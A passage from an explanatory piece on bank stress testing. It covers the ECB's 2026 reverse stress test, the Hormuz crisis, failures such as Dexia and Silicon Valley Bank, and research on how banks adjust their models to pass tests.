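Each bank also described the management actions it would take. Where banks estimated the effects, the actions would recover a material share of the lost capital, but some banks gave no estimate. The ECB considered most of the plans reasonable for one bank acting alone. It then counted how many banks planned the same actions. The table shows the shares from its report. The last column lists the likely consequences of each action, which the report doesn't trace.

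| Planned action | Share of banks | What could go wrong if many banks do it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend or cut dividends | 59% | Investors lose income from many banks together and become less willing to put in new money |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% | Companies that can't renew a loan default on their debts to other banks |
| Sell portfolios or other assets | 40% | Sellers compete for the remaining buyers, and prices fall |
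| Change interest rates on loans and deposits | 39% | Borrowers face higher costs wherever they turn, and banks bid against one another for deposits |
| Issue shares or take in new capital | 22% | Banks compete for the same investors |

Asset sales are the clearest case. About 44 banks planned them, while 55 planned to reduce or stop new business and so would be unlikely to want to buy. In the car scenario, the example bank planned to raise its ratio by selling mortgages. At a 5.5% discount, the loss on the sale cancels the benefit of holding fewer risky assets, and at any larger discount the sale lowers the ratio. The bank's staff may know this and still think a 5% discount is cautious, because they cannot know that about 43 other banks also plan to sell.

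Dividend cuts are less vulnerable to other banks doing the same thing. The bank keeps the money whatever other banks do, and a cut may even look less alarming when every bank makes one. The difficulty comes if the bank then asks the same shareholders for capital. The ECB criticised banks that planned to stop payments to investors without a solid understanding of how investors would react. It also found that some banks planned to raise capital in hostile markets, sell loans at ambitious prices, or take steps outside their own approved frameworks.

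Like the stock-picking funds of August 2007, a bank can't discover this problem by studying its own position, however carefully its staff carry out the reverse test, because the missing information is in other banks' plans. The supervisor found the problem and published the shares, so that every bank could check its own plans again.

### The Strait of Hormuz

A real crisis soon gave supervisors something to compare with the banks' scenarios. In late February 2026, about eleven weeks after the ECB's announcement, war broke out with Iran, and the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, closed. The financial technology company FIS recorded in *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* that oil had risen above $100 a barrel and that the International Energy Agency had authorised its largest ever release of reserves. The ECB's results, published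 on 31 July, showed that about a quarter of the banks had explicitly named a Middle East conflict, including the closure of the strait, as one of their triggers.

Whether this was foresight depends on when the banks wrote their scenarios. The ECB did not give a submission date or say whether banks could revise their scenarios after the strait closed, either in its announcement or in its results. The best evidence is from the consultancy KPMG, which wrote in *2026 ECB geopolitical stress test results* (2026) that in most cases banks had decided on their scenarios "well before" the fighting began.

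"Most" is too vague to show how many banks foresaw the closure. A quarter of the 110 banks is about 27. If 80% of all the banks had settled their scenarios by late February, the other 22 could still have added the strait to theirs, and they might account for most of the 27. Adding it would have been natural, as FIS also put two geopolitical scenarios into its paper because of the war. The number of banks that foresaw the closure could be anywhere from none to 27. The ECB could find out by asking the banks for dated drafts.

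People drew opposite lessons from the episode. ECB officials felt vindicated, according to Central Banking's *Crisis?*, because they had asked about geopolitical risk just under three months before the strait's closure threatened a global energy shock. But some banks had focused mainly on tariffs, Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* for Risk.net, under a headline about how the test "failed to see Strait".

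The officials chose the right subject, and they deserve credit for doing so before the war. But that is little evidence that the banks had found their own weak points. Tariffs had unsettled markets during 2025, so a bank that chose them may simply have picked the danger it remembered best, a habit Haldane called disaster myopia. A bank that added the strait in March would have done the same with a more recent event.

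However, a bank could prepare for the strait's closure without naming the strait in its scenario. The damage to European banks was mostly indirect. Pedro Machado, a senior ECB supervisor, told Reuters in early March that euro-area banks' assets in Iran and Israel equalled only 0.7% of their core capital. *Euro zone banks face multiple threats from Iran war, ECB supervisor says* (Canepa, 2026) reports that, even with neighbouring countries included, their exposures were slightly below 1% of total assets. Machado was more worried that energy prices would push up inflation, slow the economy and put borrowers out of work. A bank that had imagined losing energy supplies after an escalation in Ukraine would have worked through many of the same effects.

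Many banks had done something like this. KPMG found that in their scenarios the shock often spread mainly through energy prices, which bankrupted companies, raised unemployment and led more borrowers to default. KPMG called the focus on energy prices prescient. That focus is stronger evidence for the exercise than the number of banks that named the strait, because it would hold even if some of those banks had revised their list of events.

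Tariff scenarios were poorer preparation. When an export market closes, some manufacturers lose orders, demand weakens, and the central bank may be able to cut interest rates. Expensive energy raises both costs in almost every industry and prices. DPA's *Iran war poses tough test to financial markets, ECB warns* (2026) reported that by late May the ECB was warning of both higher inflation and weaker growth. A tariff scenario with falling interest rates would also have missed the bond losses that rising rates can cause.

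Even the banks with an energy scenario had assumed that their borrowers could always get the materials they needed. The war interrupted supplies of helium, urea and synthetic polymers, which many factories and farms need, and the banks found out in the spring that they couldn't check this assumption. According to KPMG, few banks had enough data to tell which of their borrowers would suffer. A loan officer may know that a customer makes fertiliser or medical equipment, but the bank's systems record only the customer's industry and country, not where it buys its materials. KPMG sells advice on such problems, so it has an interest in pointing them out, but its example is specific and plausible.

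It is also unclear how much the reverse format contributed. FIS noted that the 2025 EU-wide stress test, a conventional test that gave every bank the same adverse scenario, had already covered energy security, companies exposed to trade, and strained funding markets. Banks had therefore worked on these channels a year earlier, and may have adapted some of their 2026 energy scenarios from that test. The ECB could find out more by comparing the energy prices and defaults in each bank's scenario with what happened after February, but its published results contain no such comparison.

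### What followed

The ECB had said from the start that the exercise would not change its Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital it recommends to each bank on the basis of ordinary stress tests. But in the yearly supervisory review, the ECB may count poor methods against a bank's governance, which could raise the bank's Pillar 2 requirement, the binding part of the extra capital. This approach, which does not penalise a bank for describing a severe scenario but may penalise careless work, is close to the compromise the British regulator made in 2009.

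Supervisors planned to press banks with muted liquidity projections to improve their stress testing, and to discuss overly optimistic management actions with the banks concerned as part of capital and recovery planning (ECB 2026). More generally, the ECB told banks to examine risks in greater detail, consider several scenarios and make their boards responsible for the analysis.

The ECB has to rely on these private discussions because it names no banks in its report and rarely gives the number that had each fault. It writes that "some" banks expected too much growth and "several" projected no strain on their liquidity. An outsider can't tell whether that means five banks or thirty, so will struggle to judge in a few years whether the problem has shrunk.

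The discussions also matter because the ECB, rather than the banks, stated several of the assumptions described here. The bank that planned to sell its mortgages at a good price hadn't noticed that it was relying on other banks not to sell. The ECB has now told it so, but the assumption remains unchecked until somebody works out what the mortgages would fetch with 43 other sellers. The ECB's report describes no second round like the one in the Bank of England's system-wide exercise.

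The ECB runs its thematic stress tests only in the years between the EU-wide ones, as KPMG explains, so on the present timetable it could next repeat this comparison in 2028. Until then, each bank will continue to write its own reverse stress tests without seeing those of other banks.

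## When institutions failed, had their stress tests looked at the cause?

After a financial institution fails, investigators usually work out why, and anyone can then compare the cause with the stress test that came before. This is a harder check than the Hormuz episode, where it is unclear what the banks had foreseen. The same questions apply to each failure:

- What scenario did the testers use?
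- What did they hold fixed or leave out?
- What then happened?
- Would a reverse stress test have reached the cause with what people knew at the time?

The last answer is the least reliable because it is always a judgement by somebody who knows the outcome. The four cases here are also well known because something went wrong, so they can show that a test may miss the cause of a failure, but not how often that happens.

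### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law directed their new supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test, and three prominent economists then concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government judged them insolvent and took control, and eventually put in $187.5 billion.

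OFHEO's scenario lasted ten years. Interest rates rose steeply in one version and fell steeply in the other. For house prices, OFHEO used their path in the south-central states around Texas from 1984 to 1993. Prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling by 11% from peak to trough. In the actual crash, house prices fell by 18% nationally.

OFHEO's model contributed at least as much to the failure as its mild scenario did. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen ran OFHEO's published equations with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. Even with these inputs, the model predicted that about 0.5% of borrowers would default within two years, when the true figure was 2% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. OFHEO had estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In the data from before 2000,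 a borrower whose loan exceeded 90% of the house's value was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 that borrower was 16 times as likely to default.

Frame and colleagues then reran the test on the companies' main product, the 30-year fixed-rate mortgage, keeping OFHEO's scenario and changing only the model. The law required capital of at least 0.45% of the loans guaranteed.

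| Model | Projected loss when the government took over, basis points | When the loss first exceeds 45 basis points |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | 51 | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | 170 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated, with added data such as local unemployment and credit scores | 370 | Near the end of 2007 |

Updating the model would therefore have given less than a year's warning. The fullest model would already have projected a loss of 67 basis points in the third quarter of 2006, two years ahead, but that projection used the actual path of house prices, which nobody knew in 2006.

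OFHEO's test also left out future lending. It covered only the loans that the companies held or guaranteed on the test date, but more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Taken literally, the improved test implies that if the same crash had come two years earlier, both companies could have survived it with no capital, which Frame and colleagues find implausible. Officials had debated whether to include new loans in the 1990s, and in 2002 Congress's audit office advised against it because any guess about them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving them out also meant assuming that they wouldn't matter.

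A reverse stress test run on OFHEO's model would have made the companies look strong, because the model underestimated defaults. But staff could have worked backwards without any model of house prices. A guarantor with the minimum capital of 45 basis points and a fee of 20 basis points a year (roughly the companies' long-run average) can absorb losses of 85 basis points over two years. If it loses 40% of the loan whenever a borrower defaults, it fails when about 2.1% of borrowers default in that time. The 40% is invented and the calculation ignores running costs, but the answer is close to what happened.

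The staff would then have had to ask what kind of lending could make one borrower in 47 default. Changes in lending standards were well documented, and a model re-estimated on current data would have shown expected defaults climbing from 2005. But house-price records contained no national fall of this size, and the credit rating agencies also failed to foresee one. A reverse test would probably have led the staff to the right scenario, but the board could still have called it far-fetched.

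### Dexia, 2011

Dexia was a French and Belgian bank that lent mainly to local authorities. Governments had already rescued it in 2008. In the adverse scenario of the July 2011 EU-wide stress test, its core tier 1 ratio, a forerunner of the CET1 ratio, fell from 12.1% to 10.4%, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *KBC Bank and Dexia Capital Update* (2011). The benchmark was 5%, and Dexia came 12th of the 90 banks tested (De Groen, *A closer look at Dexia*). Less than twelve weeks later it was close to collapse, and in October the Belgian state bought the group's Belgian bank as the group broke up.

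The scenario combined a worsening euro-area debt crisis with a slump in US demand and a weaker dollar (MFSA, *Specification and Results of the EBA EU-Wide Stress Test*, 2011). Short-term interest rates rose by 1.25 percentage points, according to ForexLive's *Tests Will Apply A More Restrictive Definition Of Core Tier 1 Capital*. Government bonds lost value, but no government defaulted, because the EU had committed to preventing defaults.

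In the test, banks' balance sheets also stayed the same size. Borrowing could become more expensive, but a bank could in effect always replace debt that fell due. The European Banking Authority knew that this was generous. Its *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011) warned that a deeper crisis could affect both the cost and availability of funding, and that these knock-on effects might matter more than the direct losses on government debt.

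Dexia's trouble came from a fall in interest rates. It had made long loans and financed many of them with short-term borrowing, so it would lose money if rates rose. To protect itself, it used interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one. When rates fell, the swaps lost value and Dexia had to give its counterparties collateral to cover the difference. Its fixed-rate loans became more valuable at the same time, so on paper the bank was no worse off. But the towns that had borrowed from it didn't repay any sooner, so the gain brought in no cash to replace what Dexia had handed over.

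In the summer of 2011 investors fled from southern European government bonds into German ones, which pushed long-term rates down. By early October Dexia had to post more than €46 billion of collateral, according to *Dexia* (2013), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes. The bank's financial managers had not planned for a fall in long-term rates. Each further drop of 0.10 percentage points required another €1.2 billion of collateral, so a fall of one point would have required €12 billion. This is consistent with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 25 July 2012 on measure SA.34440 (12/C)* (2012), which gives a deliberately vague range of €5 billion to €20 billion or more for the extra collateral needed that summer.

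Dexia was also losing cash in other ways in the same months. After the rating agency Moody's threatened a downgrade, it lost €22 billion of unsecured short-term funding. Bonds that governments had guaranteed in the first rescue came due. The bank announced a quarterly loss of almost €4 billion, and in October depositors in Belgium and Luxembourg began withdrawing their money. By then Dexia was borrowing mostly against securities, and it was running out of them to pledge.

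The European Commission defended the stress test by pointing out that debt markets had worsened since July (Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011)), but Dexia's funding was already weak before then. In April an independent trustee had told the Commission that Dexia had missed its target for stable funding (the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 28 December 2012 on State aid SA.33760* (2014)). Dexia had cut its short-term borrowing needs from €260 billion in October 2008 to €96 billion by June 2011. The officials who dealt with the bank knew that it still depended on nervous lenders, but the test had no way to take this into account.

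The chairman of the European Banking Authority later conceded that the test had failed to reassure markets, especially because of how it treated government debt (City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*). Critics had complained that no government defaulted in the scenario. Adding a default would have increased Dexia's losses and might have made it fail, but the test would still not have covered the swaps.

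Passing the tests also did some harm. The Cour des comptes found that the results had made the bank, the governments and the Commission more confident that Dexia could bear a worse crisis. Dexia admitted to the court that after the 2010 test it had concluded it needed no more capital. In that test, supervisors had applied losses on government bonds only to banks' trading books, while Dexia held most of its bonds outside its trading book. Supervisors corrected this in 2011, and Dexia passed again.

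Whether a reverse test would have found the cause depends on the failure point. If Dexia had asked what could push its capital ratio from 12.1% to 5%, its staff would have looked for huge losses on loans and bonds. They would probably have reached the cause if they had asked what could leave the bank without cash, because they would have had to list every contract that could require a payment, including swaps on more than €1,000 billion. The collateral due on those swaps after a one-point fall in rates is a routine calculation. Such a fall was also plausible, since a crisis in Greece or Italy was the most obvious reason for investors to buy German bonds.

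### British pension funds, 2022

Many British employers promised their staff a pension linked to salary. The money needed today to fund such a pension rises when interest rates fall, so pension schemes buy long-dated gilts (British government bonds), which rise in value at the same time. Schemes that couldn't afford enough gilts used liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrowed money to buy more.

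Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million from pension schemes, borrows £200 million and buys £300 million of gilts. Long gilts might lose about 20% of their original value for each percentage point that yields rise.

| Rise in yields | Gilts, £ million | Debt, £ million | Schemes' money left, £ million | Gilts as a multiple of schemes' money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 200 | 100 | 3 |
| 1 point | 240 | 200 | 40 | 6 |
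| 1.5 points | 210 | 200 | 10 | 21 |
| 1.67 points | 200 | 200 | 0 | |

After a rise of one point, the fund can return to a multiple of three by collecting £40 million from the schemes or by selling £120 million of gilts, half of what it has left.

On 23 September 2022 the UK government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them, and gilt yields jumped. The Bank of England told Parliament that the rise in 30-year yields over four days was more than twice the largest since 2000. LDI funds needed collateral at once, and those that couldn't get it from their pension schemes had to sell gilts into a falling market, which raised yields again. The Bank began buying gilts on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion by mid-October.

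LDI funds faced no supervisory stress test like the one for banks, although in 2018 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had looked at borrowing by pension funds and other investors and called for closer monitoring. The funds' managers kept buffers against higher yields, and many could absorb a rise of 1 to 1.5 percentage points. Unlike Dexia, they had considered the right variable and the right direction, but they had paid less attention to how quickly they could raise more money. Some funds pooled the money of many small schemes, whose trustees could take a week or more to approve a payment, and gilt yields rose faster than that.

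The pension schemes' own funding was improving. Rising yields reduced the present value of the pensions they had promised, in many cases by more than their assets fell. A test of whether a scheme could eventually pay its pensioners would have shown its position improving during the crisis.

A reverse test is easy for a single fund, and the table already gives the result, a yield rise of 1.67 points. It would have been hard to convince anyone that this could happen within days. Yields had risen by more than 2 points since January, so the size of the move was plausible, but no rise in two decades of data had been so fast. The fund's manager would still have assumed that somebody would buy its gilts. That depended on how many other funds would be selling, which the manager couldn't see. An authority could have found out by asking all the funds the same question, as the Bank did in its system-wide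 exercise two years later.

In March 2023 the Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points, with a further margin for day-to-day needs. The fund in the example could then hold no more than £200 million of gilts for its £100 million. The people responsible stated and checked the assumption only after the event.

### Silicon Valley Bank, 2023

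Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose, the bonds lost value. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of them at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. The two amounts together were more than 80% of its deposits at the end of 2022.

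Silicon Valley Bank had never taken the Federal Reserve's supervisory stress test when it failed. The Federal Reserve had relaxed its rules in 2019, and under the new timetable the bank would have faced its first test in 2024.

It is debatable how much the looser rules mattered. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. Michael Barr, who led the review, had succeeded the official who oversaw the 2019 changes (KQED, 2023), so he had some reason to stress them. The review also blamed a general shift towards gentler supervision. bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* called conclusions of this kind the most interesting and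 most nebulous in the document.

If the bank had taken the 2023 test, the falling interest rates in the scenario would have raised the value of its bonds. Schuermann recommends a second scenario with rising rates, but even that might not have been enough. The bank planned to keep most of its bonds until they matured, so accounting rules let it record them at cost. At the end of 2022 those bonds were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, and the bank had only about $16 billion of capital. A capital test with rising rates would have left out the $15 billion unless it also assumed that depositors would withdraw their money and force the bank to sell the bonds.

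The bank's own tests came much closer to the cause. The review found that the bank's models had shown large losses from higher rates, beyond the limits the board had set. Managers responded in 2022 by assuming that deposits would stay longer, which reduced the modelled losses. For example, a bank might fund $100 million of bonds with $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If the bonds lose 6% of their value for each point that rates rise, they lose $12 million when rates rise by 2 points, which is more than the bank's capital. Deposits that pay little interest are worth more to the bank when rates are high, and this gain offsets more of the loss if the deposits are assumed to stay longer.

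| Assumed life of deposits | Loss on bonds, $ million | Gain on deposits, $ million | Net loss, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.0 | 1.8 | 10.2 |
| 5 years | 12.0 | 9.2 | 2.8 |

The loss exceeds the bank's capital with the shorter life, but the bank looks safe with the longer one, even though it has sold no bonds. The results of Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity tests also depended on its assumptions. When the bank failed the tests, its managers arranged some extra funding but also adopted less cautious assumptions. Meanwhile, they had removed hedges against rising rates because they were more worried that falling rates would reduce profits.

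The Federal Reserve's (2023) first finding was that the bank had failed to manage these risks. It then found that its own supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about the ones they identified.

A reverse test would have easily identified this cause, since the example bank's deposit scenario has the same elements. A two-day run would have seemed incredible, but the bank could have seen that it wouldn't survive even a two-month run. Its managers could still have dismissed the result. Staff had already found that the bank's safety depended on how long depositors would stay, and managers used that knowledge to improve the figures. They could have checked their assumption about how long depositors would stay by asking how many of the deposits were above the insurance limit (almost all) and how many of the depositors took advice from the same few investors.

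### A weakness that banks repaired

The EU test that Dexia passed also helped strengthen other banks. Based on their balance sheets at the end of 2010, 20 of the 90 banks would have fallen below the 5% benchmark, with a combined shortfall of €26.8 billion. The European Banking Authority had said it would count any capital raised by the end of April 2011, and banks added about €50 billion in those four months. In the published results, which included this capital, only eight fell short, by a combined €2.5 billion. The change was greatest in Ireland, where the three banks' combined ratio in the adverse scenario rose from -0.1% without the new capital to 9.8% with it.

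The test was not the only reason the banks raised capital. Some of the money came from governments or from restructuring plans already under way, and Ireland was in an international rescue programme. But the authority reports that banks acted partly with the test in mind, and the deadline gave them a reason to hurry. The US test of 2009 had a similar effect on the banks with shortfalls. In both cases the weakness was too little capital, which these tests measure and investors already suspected. The two cases are good evidence that a test can get banks to repair a known kind of weakness, but weaker evidence that it can expose a hidden assumption.

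Repairs of this kind rarely become well known, because a bank that fixes its weakness may never get into trouble. This makes any list of failures a misleading guide to how well the tests work. Suppose that 100 banks each have one serious weakness, and that one in ten unrepaired weaknesses leads to failure. If a good test finds 90 of the weaknesses and the banks repair them, ten remain and one bank fails. If a useless test finds none, ten banks fail. In both cases, somebody who studied only the failures would find that the test had missed the cause every time. Fewer banks fail with the good test, but an outsider doesn't know how many weaknesses there were at the start, and so can't tell whether failures were rare because of the test or because of luck.

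A stress test can miss a failure without being faulty. Frame and colleagues point out that OFHEO could have chosen a scenario so extreme that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could never fail, but the cost might well have exceeded the benefit. If a supervisor deliberately tests for a one-in-25-year recession, some banks will fail in a worse one. A test is easier to fault when the cause of the failure was no rarer than the scenario tested, as with Dexia, whose lenders were already nervous in the spring of 2011, and Silicon Valley Bank, whose bonds had been losing value for a year.

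## Do stress tests produce new information, or do banks learn to pass them?

Economists have looked beyond four well-known failures to judge stress tests, comparing test results with dozens of banking crises, banks' later loan losses and share prices. They found that the tests give investors new information, but that European banks changed their models in ways that made their results look better.

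### Why accuracy is hard to judge

A stress test predicts what would happen in a scenario that almost never occurs. If a supervisor projects card losses of 9% at 10% unemployment, and unemployment then stays at 5%, the actual losses don't show whether the projection was right. Even a real slump may not show this. US unemployment rose above 10% for several months in 2020, but government payments and loan holidays kept many borrowers from defaulting.

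Researchers get around this by putting the unemployment and growth that actually occurred into a test's models, then comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. Frame and colleagues could expose the fault in OFHEO's model this way because house prices had crashed. In quieter times, the method can't show how models would differ in a severe downturn. Suppose two models both predict card losses of 4% a year at 5% unemployment, and both add one point of losses for each further point of unemployment up to 7%. Above 7%, the first model still adds one point and the second adds three, so at 10% unemployment they predict losses of 9% and 15%. The two models have identical records as long as unemployment stays below 7%, so those records can't show which would be more accurate at 10%.

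According to Niepmann and Stebunovs in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, a 2017 study by Philippon, Pessarossi and Camara found that the European stress tests of 2011 and 2014 were informative. The study found no sign that the scenarios or loss estimates favoured banks of a particular size or type of owner.

Federal Reserve economists Niepmann and Stebunovs used the same method on the 2014 and 2016 tests. They inferred the banks' models from the published projections, which give each bank's loss rates by country, year and type of loan. They then entered the actual growth, inflation and unemployment of 2013 to 2016 into these models. For 45 banks, the predictions explained about half of the variation in actual loss rates. This is accurate enough to help a supervisor decide which bank to examine first, but those years contained no crisis on the scale of 2008. Actual loss rates were also well above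 the predicted ones. Niepmann and Stebunovs attribute this gap to different definitions of a loss, though optimistic models could also produce it.

Kupiec (2020), in *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments*, is more sceptical about the models' foundations. Using US data, he found at best weak links between banks' performance and the economic variables in stress scenarios. This may be partly because most data come from ordinary years, when small changes in unemployment hardly affect a bank. Modellers still have to use these data to estimate the effect of a severe slump.

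### The record before crises

On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland's banks that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three largest banks collapsed less than two months later. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, quote this assessment as typical. They knew of no pre-crisis test of a whole banking system that had identified the build-up of risk, and they think the reassuring results made matters worse.

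Harsher scenarios would not necessarily have helped. Borio and colleagues recreated a stress test that was common at the time for securities backed by loans. These securities had never been through a crisis, so banks often assumed that they would behave like corporate bonds with the same credit rating. The recreated test starts in February 2007 and uses the highest default rates ever recorded for such bonds, essentially those of the Great Depression. It also cuts the price of the remaining securities by three times the worst annual loss since 1990. Actual prices still fell much further than in the test for every rating except the highest. The more severe scenario kept the hidden assumption that the securities would behave like corporate bonds.

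In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann examined 43 banking crises in 30 countries from 1974 to 2008. For each crisis, they built a simple model of economic growth using only pre-crisis data. They applied the model's worst forecasting error as a shock a year before the crisis and compared the simulated fall in growth with the real one.

| Crises | Number | Real fall in growth worse than the simulated one |
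|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 29 |
| Began before 2007 | 32 | 18 |
| Began in 2007 or 2008 | 11 | 11 |
| Followed three years of growth above 2% on average | 29 | 24 |
| Followed three years of growth below 2% on average | 14 | 5 |

The simulated scenarios were too mild in most cases, especially after good years. The simulation models an economy without banks, so the table shows only what happens when testers take their worst case from the past. The Federal Reserve's rule that unemployment in its test scenario must rise to at least 10%, however low it starts, partly corrects this fault.

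Borio and colleagues also found that only a little over half of the crises followed weak or unstable growth, a finding the rule doesn't address. Yet most stress tests assume that an economic slump causes the trouble at the banks. Borio and colleagues argue that a banking system is unstable if it breaks down after a shock of ordinary size. If a model leaves out this fragility, the tester has to assume an enormous shock to produce any damage, and nobody takes such a shock seriously in a boom.

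They are more hopeful about tests run once a crisis has started, when the dangers are visible and bankers are more willing to listen. The US test of 2009 fits this account, as does the last row of the table, where the simulated stress was severe enough in nine of 14 cases.

### What investors learn

If a test only repeated what investors already knew, publishing the results would not move prices. Niepmann and Stebunovs cite a 2017 study by Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, which found that US banks' share prices moved more than usual around the publication of results, and that trading increased. The researchers measured the size of each move and ignored its direction, so good news about one bank could not cancel out bad news about another. A 3% rise and a 3% fall, for example, give an average move of 3% rather than zero.

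Such reactions show that the results contained new information, but investors may be reacting to something other than a bank's safety. A bank with a better result can expect a lower capital requirement and may pay higher dividends, so its shares can rise even if its loans are as risky as before. The supervisor's motives can also affect the figures. A 2015 study by Bird and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve appeared to skew projected capital ratios upwards for large banks and downwards for poorly capitalised ones. Banks that benefited were less likely to strengthen their capital afterwards.

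Other researchers use market prices to check the tests. They estimate how far a bank's shares would fall if the whole market crashed, and ask whether the remaining value would be a large enough percentage of its assets. Suppose a bank has debts of €146 billion and its shares are worth €12 billion. If a crash halves the value of the shares to €6 billion, the bank's assets, measured as its debts plus the value of its shares, are €152 billion. If the bank needs 5% of that, or €7.6 billion, it is €1.6 billion short.

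Acharya, Engle and Pierret's *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* found that this method and the official tests projected similar losses. The official tests did worse on risk weights. According to Niepmann and Stebunovs, Acharya and colleagues found no correlation across banks between the weights and the risk implied by market prices. A test can therefore project losses correctly and still overstate or understate a bank's capital ratio. The example bank ended its recession with €11.4 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 11.4%. If its mortgages were as risky as business loans and deserved a weight of 100% instead of 50%, the ratio would be 8.1%.

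In Europe, official stress tests and market-based estimates gave very different results. Steffen (2014) points out in *Robustness, Validity, and Significance of the ECB's Asset Quality Review* that the official 2010 test found a total capital shortfall of only €3.5 billion, and the 2011 test an even smaller one. By the autumn of 2011, banks were struggling to borrow. Market-based estimates of the shortfall for 2011 were much higher. But market prices are a poor check in a boom. Borio and colleagues show that the price of insurance against a banking collapse was unusually low before 2007 and rose only after the trouble had begun.

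### Models that changed with the test

In the EU-wide tests, banks use their own models, so a bank that dislikes its result can revise its model before the next test. Niepmann and Stebunovs looked for such revisions in the results of 50 banks. They inferred the banks' models for each year, ran each year's models on the scenario and loans of both years, and added up the losses under the adverse scenario.

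| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
|---|---|---|
| Banks' 2014 models | €254 billion | €237 billion |
| Banks' 2016 models | €387 billion | €179 billion |

Projected losses fell by €75 billion, from €254 billion in the 2014 test to €179 billion in the later one. They would have fallen by only €17 billion if the banks had kept their 2014 models. But the newer models would have produced far higher losses in the 2014 test, so they were not milder in general. In each test, the models the banks used produced lower losses than the other set would have.

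Part of this pattern could be a statistical artifact of errors in the inferred models. These errors matter more when a model is applied to a scenario it was not fitted to. Doubling a 2% loss rate adds two percentage points, while halving it removes only one, so errors tend to raise the total.

The results for individual banks are harder to explain in this way. The banks whose losses would have risen most because of the new scenario and their new loans also had the model changes that reduced losses most. For each extra 10% of losses from the scenario and loans, the model changes typically removed about 8%. Without those changes, projected losses would have been higher by an average of 2.8% of a bank's CET1 capital, and by 12% at the 20 banks that gained most. For the example bank, 12% would be €1.7 billion, or 170 basis points.

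Niepmann and Stebunovs conclude that banks adjusted their models on purpose. They found that changes in the share of bad loans didn't explain the revisions, and that banks with more freedom to design their own models reduced their projected losses more. Investors seem to have understood this. When the 2016 results came out, the banks whose model changes had reduced projected losses the most saw their shares do better and the cost of insuring their debt rise more, which makes sense if investors expected them to hold less capital.

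A more innocent explanation is that supervisors compare banks' projections with their own benchmarks, so a bank whose estimates had been unusually cautious might have moved closer to the others. The models' predictions did become more alike, and the 2016 models predicted actual losses in 2013 to 2016 about as well as the 2014 models did. But that accuracy is weak evidence of good faith, because a bank can choose between models that perform equally well in ordinary years, as with the two card-loss models. It has an obvious reason to prefer the one that predicts smaller losses in a slump.

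### Gaming a test that uses the supervisor's models

American banks can't revise the Federal Reserve's models, but they can learn to predict the results. Glasserman and Tangirala, in another study that Niepmann and Stebunovs summarise, found that banks' projected losses in the 2013 US test were almost perfectly correlated with those in the 2014 test. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because card lenders lose more than mortgage lenders in any recession and banks change their business slowly. Even so, the 2014 test added little to what supervisors had learned from the 2013 test about how the banks ranked.

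Repeating a similar scenario also leaves the same things untested. Two banks with different exposures can report the same loss under one scenario, as in the earlier example of unemployment and property prices, so a bank could shift its risks from one factor to the other between tests without changing its result.

Banks can also buy protection that fits the scenario. Barr said some bought "macro hedges" in the late 2010s, contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession extremely unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

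Suppose the example bank buys a one-year contract that pays €2 billion if share prices fall by half. If investors put the chance of such a fall at 1%, the contract costs about €20 million. In the test, share prices fall by 58%, so the bank collects the €2 billion. Its capital ratio falls by 140 basis points instead of 340. Its stress capital buffer therefore drops from 3.9% to the minimum of 2.5%, and it needs €1.4 billion less capital.

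In a real downturn, the bank's hedging contract might expire before share prices fell far enough to trigger a payout. By then investors might put the chance of a crash at 25%, and a new contract would cost €500 million. The bank's safety would depend on the crash coming before the contract expired or on new protection staying cheap, and the test checked neither assumption. According to Barr, supervisors eventually dealt with these hedges.

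### Should supervisors publish the test in advance?

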